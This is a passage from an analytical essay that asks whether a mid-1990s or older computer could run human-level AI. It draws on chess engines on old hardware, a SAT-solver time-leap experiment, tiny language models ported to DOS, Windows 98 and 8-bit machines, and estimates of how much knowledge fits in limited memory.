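| 1,090,000 | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

This time Hippke used recorded speeds for Stockfish on old processors instead of general MIPS ratings, and he moved the date for reaching Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. His figures seem to point to an earlier year than 1997. A rating of 2850 takes roughly 83,000 positions per move. The ratings assume 22.5 seconds per move, so the program would need to examine about 3,700 positions a second, and he lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 at 6,200. The 1997 date would follow if the program had only about one second per move, but the players in the Deep Blue match had about three minutes. Hippke warned that his matching of speeds to years could be off by a factor of a few, so "the mid-1990s" is about as exact as the evidence allows.

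Neither experiment used an old computer, but hobbyists have. In *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* (2017), hammerklavier, a member of the chess forum TalkChess, reported getting Stockfish 6 to run on machines older than a Pentium II after more than two years of failed attempts. A 33 MHz 486 with 48 MB of memory examined 500 to 1,000 positions a second, and a 75 MHz Pentium with 64 MB examined 6,200 to 7,400. The program also ran on a 386 with 16 MB.

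Those tests measured speed, not playing strength. In a thread begun by Vinvin, *[Oldies] What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?* (2016), another member, bnemias, reported a small match. Stockfish 6, on a device about as fast as a 50 MHz 486, played M-Chess, a leading PC program of the early 1990s, on a much faster machine. Stockfish scored 12.5 points out of 14, even though M-Chess examined 60 times as many positions a second. bnemias guessed that Stockfish would rate 2600 to 2800 on such hardware, which is grandmaster strength but a little below Kasparov.

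### What it cost to make the program

These tests bear only on running adequacy. Developing Stockfish 8 also took a great deal of computing, although it wasn't trained the way a language model is. Since 2013 volunteers have lent processor time to Fishtest, which tests each proposed change by playing the changed program against the current one, often for tens of thousands of games. The developers keep the change only if the result is statistically significant. The release notes for Stockfish 16 mention tens of thousands of processor cores. By November 2026 Fishtest had played more than 10.3 billion games and used over 20,900 years of processor time, though only the work of the first few years went into Stockfish 8.

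A single test would have been a large project in 1995. Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation* (2020) reports a test of 60,000 games in which each side had ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. That takes one modern core about three weeks. By Hippke's figures, a modern core examines about 700 times as many positions a second as the 75 MHz Pentium, so the Pentium would need about 40 years for the same games. A company with 300 Pentiums could have run the test in under two months, but not thousands of such tests. It could still have found the biggest improvements, because a large gain in strength shows up within a few hundred games.

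That 60,000-game test evaluated a new way to score positions. In 2020 the developers added a small neural network called an NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), which has since completely replaced the handwritten rules. A typical move changes little on the board, so the program recalculates only the parts of the network that the move affects. This reduces the computation enough for the network to run on an ordinary processor, without a graphics chip. The program examined only half as many positions a second as before (Copeland, *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, 2020), but scored them so much better that it gained about 90 points.

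Training the network takes a lot of computation because another program must reliably score a huge number of positions. In *Games for Training NNUE?* (2023), chrisw estimated that 120 cores produced two to three billion scored positions a week. Stockfish's notes for version 18 mention training on over 100 billion positions, with scores from another program, Leela Chess Zero. At chrisw's rate, 120 cores would take about 40 weeks to score that many, and the 1995 Pentium would take more than 60,000 years. This leaves out the computation needed to make Leela, whose much larger network had learned from more than 2.5 billion games against itself by June 2025.

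The NNUE version is hard to run on an old PC because its 2020 network took up about 20 MB, more memory than a typical 486 had. In a 2020 revival of the TalkChess thread, Zenmastur recalled a 486 workstation at home that could easily have had 64 MB, and thought an unusually good machine of the time could have met the requirements. Another member suggested shrinking the network to fit. Leela is less suited to old machines than Stockfish. Hippke found that Leela reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but that Stockfish 8 reached the same level with half the computing and Leela's strength fell off faster on slower machines.

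Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wanted to keep the computing used in development out of the comparison. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he offered up to $10,000 for a careful experiment with old and new programs. He asked people to exclude stored openings, endgame tables and learned scoring rules if producing them took more computing than the old program's makers could have afforded. In a later comment on results from Hippke, Christiano said he had chosen Stockfish 8 over the NNUE versions to separate out the effect of computing during development and look only at computing during play. On that basis, a team with a program from 20 years in the future could have won the 1995 world computer championship while spending about a fiftieth as much on computing as the winner.

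Using Stockfish 8 excludes the computing needed to train a network, but Fishtest still did much to shape the program's handwritten rules, so Christiano's separation is incomplete. This also complicates the verdict on McCarthy. The computing needed for strong chess fell greatly, as he had predicted, by a factor of fifty on Christiano's estimate and a hundred or more on Hippke's. But much of the reduction came from proposing small changes and having computers play millions of games to see which worked, rather than from understanding better how people play. With NNUE, the developers stopped writing down chess knowledge altogether. They used more computing to make the program and got better play from the same machine, which is the reverse of what McCarthy had in mind.

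### New solvers on a 1999 computer

A similar experiment outside chess avoids most of the problem of development costs. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared programs for the satisfiability problem, or SAT. These programs determine whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true or false for each variable. SAT is NP-complete, and people write the solvers by hand.

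One team had three solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a computer from 2019. The other had three solvers from 2016 to 2019 running on a Pentium III from 1999. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems. Both sets of solvers also ran on the computers of their own time. The table gives the average share of problems solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
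| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 26% | 40% |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 47% | 96% |

The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than the old solvers on the new one. The teams tied at 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one of a team's three solvers solved. Two decades of better ideas therefore helped about as much as two decades of better hardware. This is good evidence for McCarthy's view on a task where people wrote the program.

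The new solvers also depended on the new hardware, where they solved twice as many problems as on the old. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, came last of the three on the Pentium III, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern processors. The researchers had to reject many recent test problems as too large for the old computer, which probably made the old computer's results look better, and they warn that other problem sets might give different results.

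### Why chess may be a special case

The second premise of the rescue argument is true for chess. A program exists that can run on a mid-1990s home computer and play about as well as the world champion of the time, at a useful speed. Hippke expects similar gains in other areas, with future programs getting 100 to 1,000 times more out of today's hardware. That is a large generalization from one game, and he noted that no program could make an Atari drive a car.

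The share of progress that comes from software also varies widely. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke compared Stockfish versions from 2013 and 2021 and credited software with 50% to 70% of the gain in rating. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) examines fields including chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. It attributes between 49% and 94% of the improvement in each field to computing power, which had to grow exponentially to produce steady gains in performance.

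One reader of Christiano's post objected that chess is far from typical of AI. People can measure the progress of chess programs over decades because they improved through many small tricks, without any breakthrough that made the older programs irrelevant. Programmers in 1997 already knew that alpha-beta search with a decent scoring rule plays good chess, and Stockfish 8 is a much better program of the same kind. McCarthy's claim, however, is about human-level AI, for which nobody had even a basic design.

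Chess also needs little computer memory. The rules fit on a page, and a program that stores little else can work out much of what it needs by searching. A conversational program can't work out by searching what a hospital is or who wrote *Hamlet*. It needs such facts beforehand, and storing them takes memory.

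## Small language models running on old machines

Despite the memory language models need, programmers have run some on home computers from the 1990s, and even on a few designs from the 1970s and 1980s. The models are tiny, and most can only continue children's stories.

### A Windows 98 computer

In December 2024 EXO Labs, a company that makes software for running AI models on ordinary computers, bought a Windows 98 PC on eBay for £118.88. It had a 350 MHz Pentium II processor and 128 MB of memory. According to the company's *Running Llama on Windows 98* (2024), its engineers started from llama2.c, a 700-line program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that runs language models built like Meta's Llama 2. They adapted the program for a late-1990s compiler and copied the trained weights over a cable from a modern laptop.

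They ran two small models that Karpathy had trained on children's stories. They also estimated the speed of Llama 3.2 1B, a general-purpose model that Meta released in 2024. In the table, the implied speed is 2N operations per token times tokens per second.

| Model | Weights | Tokens per second | Implied speed | Time for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stories260K | 260,000 | 39.31 | 20 million FLOP/s | 2.5 seconds |
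| stories15M | 15 million | 1.03 | 31 million FLOP/s | 97 seconds |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23 billion | 0.0093 (estimate) | 23 million FLOP/s | 3 hours |

The computer did roughly the same amount of arithmetic per second with every model, so its output slowed in proportion to the model's size. Llama 3.2 1B has about 4,700 times as many weights as the smallest model and was about 4,200 times slower.

The processor's theoretical peak is about 350 million FLOP/s, so the program reached only 6% to 9% of it. A supercomputer of McCarthy's time could have run the smallest model even at similarly low efficiency. At a tenth of its peak speed, a CDC 7600 from 1969 would generate about seven tokens a second, and the model's weights take up only about a megabyte.

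### Weights that do not fit in memory

The figure for Llama 3.2 1B is less reliable than the other two because EXO Labs did not run the whole model. The engineers timed a piece of it that fitted in memory, measured how fast the PC could read its disk, and estimated the model's speed from the two results. At that speed, a 100-token reply, or about 75 words, would take three hours. Reading a 20-token question first would add more than half an hour.

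The disk matters because the model uses all its weights for every token, from the first layer to the last. Even at one byte each, the weights fill 1.2 GB, almost ten times the PC's memory, so the program has to overwrite the early layers to make room for the later ones. When it starts the next token, the first layer is no longer in memory, and it has to read the whole model from the disk again.

The estimate of 0.0093 tokens a second, or 107 seconds per token, is probably optimistic. If the machine calculates as fast as it did with the 15-million-weight model, the arithmetic alone takes 80 seconds per token. That leaves 27 seconds to read at least 1.2 GB, which requires about 45 MB a second. The usual disk connection of 1998 carried at most 33 MB a second, and most disks were slower. A program could read and calculate at the same time, but EXO Labs had not yet written one that could run the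 model from disk. A short reply could well take five hours or more.

### Thirty years of PCs running the same program

In April 2025, the programmer Yeo Kheng Meng adapted llama2.c for DOS, the operating system that most PCs used before Windows. He ran Karpathy's four story models on a range of computers, so his results compare the machines better than separate tests by different people would. The table gives some of his speeds in tokens per second, with a dash where he has no result.

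| Processor | Memory | 260,000 weights | 15 million | 42 million | 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 486 at 66 MHz (early 1990s) | 32 MB | 2.08 | – | – | – |
| Pentium MMX at 200 MHz (1996) | 96 MB | 15.32 | 0.43 | – | – |
| Pentium III at 667 MHz (2001) | 512 MB | 80.04 | 2.35 | 0.89 | – |
| Pentium M at 1.7 GHz (2004) | 2 GB | 331.6 | 11.55 | 4.42 | 1.71 |
| Core i5 at 1.7 GHz (2020) | 16 GB | 386.36 | 10.51 | 3.89 | 1.53 |
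| Ryzen 5 at 3.8 GHz (2024) | 128 GB | 927.27 | 15.95 | – | – |

The oldest machines ran out of memory for the larger models before they became too slow to run them. The smallest model's speed on the 486 implies about 1.1 million FLOP/s, a twentieth of what EXO Labs got from the Pentium II. At that rate the 15-million-weight model would produce about one token every 28 seconds, but it doesn't fit in memory. Yeo's program loads the whole file into memory, and the file Karpathy published for this model is 61 MB, almost twice what the 486 had. The 42-million-weight model takes about 168 MB, too much for the 1996 laptop.

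The gaps for the 2024 desktop have a different cause, a memory error that Yeo suspects is caused by a fault in the DOS software or in how the new processor supports it. The desktop's lead over a 2004 laptop is also surprisingly small, probably because the program does one calculation at a time on one core, while recent processors get most of their speed from doing many at once.

### Fewer bits for each weight

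Karpathy's files use four bytes, or 32 bits, for each weight. A programmer can reduce this by storing each weight less precisely, which is called quantization. The usual method splits the weights into groups of a few dozen and stores one scale for each group. If the largest weight in a group is 0.254, dividing it by 127 gives a scale of 0.002. The program then stores each weight as the nearest whole number of steps of that size, from −127 to 127. A weight of 0.0371 becomes 19 steps, which the program later reads as 0.038. Each number fits in one byte, and the error is never more than half a step.

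*vellm*, a DOS port from 2026, uses this method to run the 15-million-weight model. The file shrinks from 61 MB to 17 MB, slightly more than a quarter of its original size because it includes the scales. The program needs about 20 MB of memory, so a computer with 24 MB can run it. On an 83 MHz Pentium OverDrive, a chip that Intel sold for upgrading 486 computers, the program generates 0.27 tokens a second, so a 200-token story takes twelve minutes. With 48 MB of memory, the same computer can run the 42-million-weight model at 0.11 tokens a second.

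Quantization reduces memory use and disk reads, and it lets a processor without floating-point hardware work mostly in whole numbers. But the processor must still use every weight for every token. Only much coarser rounding simplifies the arithmetic. In a design called BitNet, each weight is −1, 0 or 1, so the computer can add, subtract or skip a number instead of multiplying by a weight. EXO Labs considers this a promising way to run advanced models on any hardware, but nobody had released a large BitNet model when it wrote.

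Larger models on PCs often use half a byte per weight. *Benchmarking llama.cpp on legacy hardware* gives speeds for a Llama model with 6.7 billion weights, which takes up 3.8 GB at this precision instead of 27 GB. A laptop from 2011 with 8 GB of memory generates 1.9 tokens a second, a small PC from 2013 generates 2.5, and a laptop from 2025 generates about 10. The 2011 laptop, which is twelve years older than the model, could write a 100-token reply in under a minute. By the 2N rule, it does about 26 billion operations a second, a thousand times as many as the Pentium II.

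The same benchmarks suggest that the 2N rule predicts speed better on old machines than on new ones. When a program reads a question, it can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for many tokens, but when it writes an answer, it must fetch all the weights again for each token. The 2025 laptop reads about three times as fast as it writes, so fetching the weights limits its writing speed. The 2011 laptop reads and writes at almost the same speed because its processor is too slow for the fetching to matter much.

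A model that uses only some of its weights for each token needs less arithmetic but no less memory. point.free's *A 10 year old Xeon is all you need* describes a model with 25 billion weights, using 3.8 billion per token, that runs at reading speed on a server with a processor from 2016. The weights fill 25 GB of the server's 128 GB of memory, and the intermediate results stored for a very long conversation can take up another 56 GB. point.free warns that the speed would fall practically to zero if the operating system moved the weights to disk. This design therefore helps little on a 1990s computer, which is even shorter of memory than of speed.

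### What such small models can write

Karpathy trained his models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that Eldan and Li (2023) created to find out how small a model can be and still write coherent English. Models with about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest version of GPT-2, could rarely produce more than a few consistent words. Eldan and Li wondered whether these models failed because English itself was too hard for them or because ordinary training text covered too many facts and topics.

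To separate the two, they kept the grammar and storytelling but removed most of the variety. They listed about 1,500 basic words that a child of three or four would know, and had larger language models write short stories with that vocabulary. Each story had to include a verb, a noun and an adjective picked at random from the list, so that the stories wouldn't all be alike. Many also had to include a feature such as dialogue or an unhappy ending.

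Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained on this collection, could write several paragraphs with almost perfect grammar. Eldan and Li gave a 28-million-parameter model and the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the same story opening, in which Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. GPT-2 had Jane shout that she liked her soup "old and fresh". The smaller model wrote that the soup was too bitter, and that Tom apologised and found her some bread and cheese. Its story makes sense, although it repeats itself.

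Smaller models make more obvious mistakes. Eldan and Li tested one with 2.5 million parameters, which is about ten times the size of the model that ran on the 486. It knew that a tired girl goes to bed. But when a girl's mother had refused her a dog and she asked for something else instead, the model had her ask her mother for a dog again. In another test a girl called Jane asks Alice and Jack their names, and the model continued:

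> Alice smiled and said, "My name is Daisy. What's your name?"

The sentence is fluent, but it gets Alice's name wrong and asks Jane for a name she has just given. A model with 33 million parameters passed both tests.

These results support part of McCarthy's view. Writing grammatical English takes far less computing than one would have expected from the models of 2020, if the subject is narrow enough. But Eldan and Li achieved this by removing most knowledge of the world from the task, and people who ask questions usually want some of that knowledge.

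### Home computers of the 1970s and 1980s

Machines older than the 486 have even less memory, and most of their processors handle only 8 or 16 bits at a time. The hobby electronics website Hackaday described an early attempt in *LLM Ported To The C64, Kinda* (2025). A programmer called ytm got Karpathy's smallest model running on a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982 with a 1 MHz processor. The model didn't fit in the computer's 64 KB of memory, so the machine needed an extra 2 MB.

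A later project fits on an unmodified Commodore 64 because its model is much smaller, with 25,000 one-byte weights. The model is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, which works out how each token relates to earlier ones. According to adunk's *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters*, it takes about a minute to generate each token. The model "will produce broken sentences", according to the project's description, quoted in the discussion of adunk's *Soul Player C64* (2026). One reader suspected that a simple table of which words tend to follow which would predict text better, which would mean that this model gains nothing from being a transformer.

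Maddie Dreese has put the 260,000-weight story model on a Game Boy Color, a handheld games console from 1998 with an 8-bit processor. tokenfeed's *a game boy color is now running a transformer model slowly* reports that the program relies on heavy rounding and approximation, and that its output is gibberish. The model writes recognisable stories on a PC, so the approximations are probably the cause. Dreese also adapted it for an unmodified 1998 iMac, a far more powerful machine. Dreese's *TinyStories 260K for a 1998 iMac G3* describes the model as suitable for continuing children's stories but not for acting as an assistant. Another version, *paLLM TinyStories for Palm OS*, runs on Palm's pocket computers and stores the weights in 283 KB.

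The smallest program that people can hold something like a conversation with is a chatbot for the Z80, an 8-bit processor introduced in 1976. *Z80-μLM* (HarryR, 2025) describes the program, which is not a transformer. It takes up 40 KB, including the weights, and runs in 64 KB of memory. Each weight is −2, −1, 0 or 1, so four fit in a byte and the processor, which has no multiply instruction, only has to add and subtract. It takes about 100,000 such steps to produce each letter of a reply. By a rough count of the instructions in HarryR's code, that takes a few seconds at 4 MHz.

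The program breaks the user's sentence into groups of three letters and sorts these into 128 bins. The network receives only the total for each bin, along with similar totals for the earlier conversation. It therefore tolerates spelling mistakes but loses most information about word order, so it can hardly tell "open the door and turn on the lights" from "turn on the door and open the lights". Its replies are one or two words long. It answers "YES" when asked whether it is a robot and "MAYBE" when asked whether it dreams. hapticpaper's *Show HN* (2025) describes it as closer to a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, than to a modern chat model.

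None of these programs runs on the 286 that Yudkowsky mentioned, but one could probably be adapted for it. Hackaday's *Not-So-Large Language Model Fits On A Floppy Disk* describes Tiny2.1, a DOS chatbot from late 2026 with 367,000 one-byte weights. It needs 540 KB of free memory, which many 286 computers had. Its maker designed it for a 486 or a Pentium, but if a 12 MHz 286 spent 50 to 100 clock cycles on each weight, it would produce a token every 1.5 to 3 seconds. Its weights store 3,500 facts, and it makes up answers to anything else. Each fact takes about 110 bytes of weights, so a plain list of one-sentence facts would be about the same size.

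### The second premise

All these programs have running adequacy on their machines for their tasks, mostly continuing a simple story or giving a stock reply. The second premise of the rescue argument requires a program that matches people at solving problems and getting things done. HarryR says that Z80-μLM is nothing like general intelligence, and the makers of the story models don't claim general intelligence for theirs either.

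The weakness of these models doesn't refute the premise. They were chosen because they were small and easy to obtain, and a better model of the same size may exist. The Pentium II in the test performed about 25 million operations a second, so it can write five tokens a second, a normal reading speed, only if the model uses no more than 2.5 million weights on each token. A model with 120 million one-byte weights would nearly fill the computer's memory and need about ten seconds per token, or a quarter of an hour for a short reply. A patient user might accept that speed from a program as capable as a person, so the premise depends on how capable a model of 120 million bytes can be.

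## How much ability fits in an old machine

A program has to fit in a computer's memory and run at a useful speed. Memory comes first, because a patient user can put up with a slow program but can't run one that doesn't fit.

### What memory can hold

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes suspects that the 16 MB a 286 can address is too little for human-level performance, though he calls this a hunch. Testing it requires estimating how much knowledge fits in 16 MB and how much a mind needs.

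In *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, LessWrong contributor Cogliati considers which computers are too weak to run a dangerous AI. He argues that the Commodore 64's 64 KB of memory is too little for a typical vocabulary, which he puts at 20,000 words. A plain list of 10,000 English words, without definitions, takes up 75,880 bytes. He thinks 512 KB is probably too little as well. Neural networks often represent a word by a hundred or more numbers, and at one byte per number, 512 KB has room for about 5,000 words. SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that could discuss a table of toy blocks, needed roughly 512 KB and had a vocabulary of fewer than 500 words.

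Cogliati's conclusion about the Commodore 64 holds, although the argument from spelling is weaker than it looks. Word lists compress well, as he acknowledges, and a program that writes letter by letter, like the Z80 chatbot, needs no list. But the Commodore's whole memory comes to 26 bits for each of 20,000 words. Naming one word out of 20,000 takes 14 bits, so the machine could not store even two related words for each word, let alone any grammar or facts.

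In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much a language model can store. They trained models on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because they picked nearly all these details at random, a model could not guess them, and the researchers could calculate how many bits it had to store to get them right. With enough training, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per weight, in a form they could use to answer questions. Rounding each weight to one byte made no difference, but rounding to half a byte reduced the figure to 0.7 bits.

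Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight, in *How much do language models memorize?* They used random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and counted everything that helped a model reproduce them. Storing the weights at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight, so extra precision is a poor use of scarce memory.

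The table applies the 2-bit figure to four old machines. The last column shows how many biographies like those used by Allen-Zhu and Li would fit in each machine, at 54 to 65 bits per biography, including the name.

| Machine and memory | One-byte weights | Knowledge stored | Invented biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64, 64 KB | 66,000 | 0.13 million bits | 2,000 |
| Cray-1, 8 MB | 8.4 million | 17 million bits | 290,000 |
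| 286, 16 MB | 17 million | 34 million bits | 590,000 |
| Pentium II PC, 128 MB | 134 million | 268 million bits | 5 million |

These figures are generous because they leave no memory for the program itself and are for a network that only recalls facts. They also depend on well-chosen training text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of useless text with one part of useful text, and showed the model each fact 100 times, it stored only a twentieth as much of the useful text as it did without the useless text.

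Turing guessed that a machine would need at most 10⁹ bits to do well in his test. The Pentium II could store about a quarter of that in weights, and the 286 about 3%. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or about 50 times what the Pentium II could hold. I doubt that any one person knows a fiftieth of that, so the Pentium II's 128 MB is not obviously too small to hold what an educated adult has learned from books.

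Using fewer bits per weight lets a machine hold more weights, but not more facts. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (July 2026) presented a model with 27 billion weights that fits in 3.9 GB, at 1.125 bits per weight. At that rate, 16 MB would hold 119 million weights and 128 MB would hold 950 million. But each weight could store at most 1.125 bits, and the 286's 16 MB would still hold only 134 million bits in total.

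### Keeping the facts on disk

A defender of the old claims can reply that these computers also had disks. Cogliati counts a disk that the computer controls as slow extra memory, unlike a cassette that someone has to start and stop by hand. Home computers in 1995 often had a few hundred megabytes of disk space, and many could read CD-ROMs, each of which could hold an encyclopaedia.

A disk helps an ordinary language model little, because the program has to read the whole model for every token. A program with a different design could leave most of its facts on the disk and fetch only the ones it needs. Byrnes gives an example to suggest that human memory works somewhat like this. A man looks at a painting and is reminded of nothing, but when a friend mentions a silly drawing she made of him at school, he sees at once that the two are alike. If his brain had compared the painting with everything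 in his memory, he wouldn't have needed the hint. Byrnes concludes that most of what a brain stores is probably dormant at any moment.

A hard disk of about 1990 could find a record in a few hundredths of a second, so a program could look up dozens of facts in the time a person takes to answer a question. For facts, this is a good reply to the argument from the 286's address space, but it works less well for skills. A program constantly uses its grammar, its ability to judge relevance and its ability to follow an argument, and it needs some of these just to decide what to look up. These skills would have to stay in memory, and nobody knows how many bytes they take.

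### How much a person knows

In 2023 Byrnes estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 GB of information. He guessed that GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 GB and would still contain a hundred times as much as any person knows about grammar, vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on. A person's knowledge of these subjects would then take up 1 GB. He thought that this sort of knowledge occupies at least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so he multiplied by ten. As a check, he noted that a person who permanently stored 100 bits a second for 25 years would accumulate 10 GB, which seemed rather high to him.

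Byrnes revised the limit to 100 GB in June 2024, after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes calculated that this might take only 3 GB with good compression, but Peek could also memorise phone books, which compress badly, and nobody knows how much visual detail he stored along with the words.

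Even the lower figure, 10 GB, is 600 times what a 286 can address and 75 times the memory of the Pentium II machine. But both figures are upper limits for a human, and a program could do without much of what people remember, such as faces, tunes and how to ride a bicycle. To fit in the 286's memory, it would have to omit 99.8% of the 10 GB or leave it on disk.

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about brains and AI hardware, raised a different objection with Byrnes, that information takes more computation to use when it is stored compactly. His example, in a comment below the post, is a three-dimensional scene. A small neural network can store the scene in very little space, but the computer must run the whole network to find the colour of a single point. A large index of the same scene takes far more space, but the computer can look up a point in a few steps. Cannell thinks brains resemble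 the index and language models resemble the small network. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* he puts the brain's capacity at perhaps 10 TB, a thousand times Byrnes's first estimate, though he is measuring the size of an efficient circuit and Byrnes is measuring the information in it.

Byrnes replied that if the brain used the extra space to save computation, it should do much less arithmetic than GPT-3 for a comparable thought, but by his figures it does ten times more. Cannell, using different figures, thought the two did about the same amount. They couldn't settle the question because nobody knows how much of a brain's activity corresponds to one pass through a language model. Byrnes kept his view but lowered his probabilities a little.

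If Cannell is right, the second premise of the rescue argument is doubtful. A programmer would have to compress the knowledge severely to fit it in an old machine, and using it in that form would take more arithmetic than the machine could do.

### Catching a ball with a 286

People who doubt that a 286 is fast enough usually bring up vision. Suppose a robot controlled by a 12.5 MHz 286 has to catch a ball thrown from three or four metres away. It takes three greyscale images of 320 by 240 pixels, finds the ball in each and works out its path. To find the ball, it combines each pixel with its eight neighbours, which takes nine multiplications and nine additions. The chip needs 13 clock cycles for a multiplication and 7 for an addition, so it spends 180 cycles, or 14.4 microseconds, on each pixel. An image has 76,800 pixels and takes 1.1 seconds, so three images take 3.3 seconds, and the ball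 lands before the robot has finished processing them.

The calculation is generous in that real software needs more than one such operation to recognise a ball. But the program doesn't need to process every pixel. If it samples one pixel from each four-by-four block, it has 4,800 to process, which takes 0.07 seconds per image. Once it has found the ball, it can process only a small rectangle around the last position, at full resolution. Human sight works in much the same way. It is sharp only in a patch about one degree across, and the eyes move to put that patch where it is needed.

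So the 286 could probably catch the ball. Part of the objection still holds, because the programmer had to know beforehand what to look for and roughly where. A person in an unfamiliar kitchen has to notice whatever matters without knowing in advance what it will be, which makes skipping fifteen pixels out of sixteen riskier. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this when he said that his 286 might have less fine motor control.

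Speed is a problem even for text, which needs no camera. Suppose the 286 has its full 16 MB of memory, filled with one-byte weights. At 50 to 100 clock cycles per weight, using every weight once would take 1 to 2.5 minutes. A language model does this for every token, so a twenty-word reply would take at least half an hour. The second premise therefore requires a program that usually accesses only a fraction of its memory at each step, unlike today's small models.

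### The best small models of late 2026

Models with fewer than a billion weights are the nearest thing to evidence of what could fit in a late-1990s PC. They have become good at following instructions and remain poor at anything that takes expert knowledge. Liquid AI, a company that specialises in small models, gives these scores for two of its own:

| Test | 230 million weights | 350 million weights | Random guessing |
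|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (obeying instructions about the form of an answer) | 71.7% | 77.0% | – |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects, usually with ten options) | 20.3% | 20.0% | about 10% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, four options) | 25.4% | 30.6% | 25% |

The smaller model does no better than chance on the science questions. Liquid AI recommends the larger model for extracting data and operating other software, but not for programming or tasks that need a lot of knowledge, according to the model's description on Ollama, a site that distributes models.

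Ability rises steeply above this size. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) uses an index that combines several tests to rate four models Alibaba released in early 2026. The model with 0.8 billion weights scores 9 points, the one with 2 billion scores 16, the one with 4 billion scores 27, and the one with 9 billion scores 32. The difference is less obvious in ordinary conversation. In *Is it possible to prevent AGI?*, Cogliati recommends trying a model of about a billion weights on a PC with 4 GB of memory, and says that in most conversations it will seem at least as smart as a ten-year-old. This is an impression rather than a test result, and the PC has 32 times as much memory as the Windows 98 machine.

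A model with a given number of weights can be much more capable now than it could two years ago. Llama 3.2 1B, the model whose speed EXO Labs estimated for its Pentium II, dates from 2024. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* reports that a newer Liquid AI model of about the same size scored higher on every benchmark in the company's comparison, although the newer model still tends to make up facts. On 30 November 2026 the research institute Ai2 released five open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights (*Introducing Olmicro*). Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, raised the largest one's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 37.4% to 77.3% without adding any weights, according to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026).

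Developers can also remove weights from a model. Le Fil IA's *Tether AI Research présente VisionPsy2, deux modèles à poids ouverts* (2026), an automated summary of a company announcement, reports that Tether AI Research cut 44% of the weights from Alibaba's 0.8-billion-weight model. The reduced model averaged 61.0 on tests with images and text, slightly above the original's 59.7.

### How far models can shrink

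Researchers at Tsinghua University tried to express this progress as a law in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They compared models by density, or ability per weight. A model has a density of 2 if a reference model would need twice as many weights to perform as well. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), they fitted a curve to 29 open models and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The number of weights needed for a given score therefore halves in the same time.

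A recent pair of models shows an even faster fall. *Qwen3.5 Small tops mobile-sized open models* reports that Alibaba's model with 9 billion weights scored 81.7% on GPQA Diamond, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released seven months earlier with 13.5 times as many weights, scored 80.1%. Alibaba's model needs much less memory, but it does nearly twice as much arithmetic per token because it uses all 9 billion of its weights each time, while OpenAI's uses only about 5 billion.

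If the model size needed for a given level of ability kept halving every 3.3 months, a model as able as Alibaba's would fit in 128 MB by the end of 2027 and in a 286 by the autumn of 2028. By 2035 it would need only a single weight, so the trend has to stop before then. It is unclear whether it will stop before such a model fits in an old machine.

It seems to have stopped already for factual knowledge, or never to have begun. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 questions about facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as the year in which a minor museum was founded. Storing such a year takes about 9 bits, however capable the model is. Li grouped the questions by obscurity and found that the share a model answers correctly depends mostly on its size, rising by 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in weights. Li's fitted line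 gives a score of about 10% for a model with 135 million weights, which would just about fill the Pentium II's memory, and 72% for one with a trillion weights.

Li then checked whether newer models do better than older ones of the same size. If density doubled every 3.5 months for facts as well, scores at a given size should have risen by about 15 points a year. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by one to two points a year, which could be due to chance. Letting a model reason before it answers added only 2.3 points on average, and nothing on the most obscure questions. Some such result was expected, because Li chose questions about facts that can't be compressed. Better training methods could still have packed more of these facts into each weight, but they did not do so in the nearly three years the models cover.

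Li accepts that skills such as reasoning and following instructions, by contrast, need less and less space, because better and more compact methods can replace worse ones. These skills must have some minimum size, but nobody has found it, and they may still have far to shrink. Cannell observes that no engineer is likely to get Unreal Engine 5, a modern 3D game engine, running on an Atari 2600. He also thinks that programmers need much less than decades to find out what a new generation of hardware can do. Progress in chess was slower than that, since PC owners waited about ten years for a program that their machines could have run all along.

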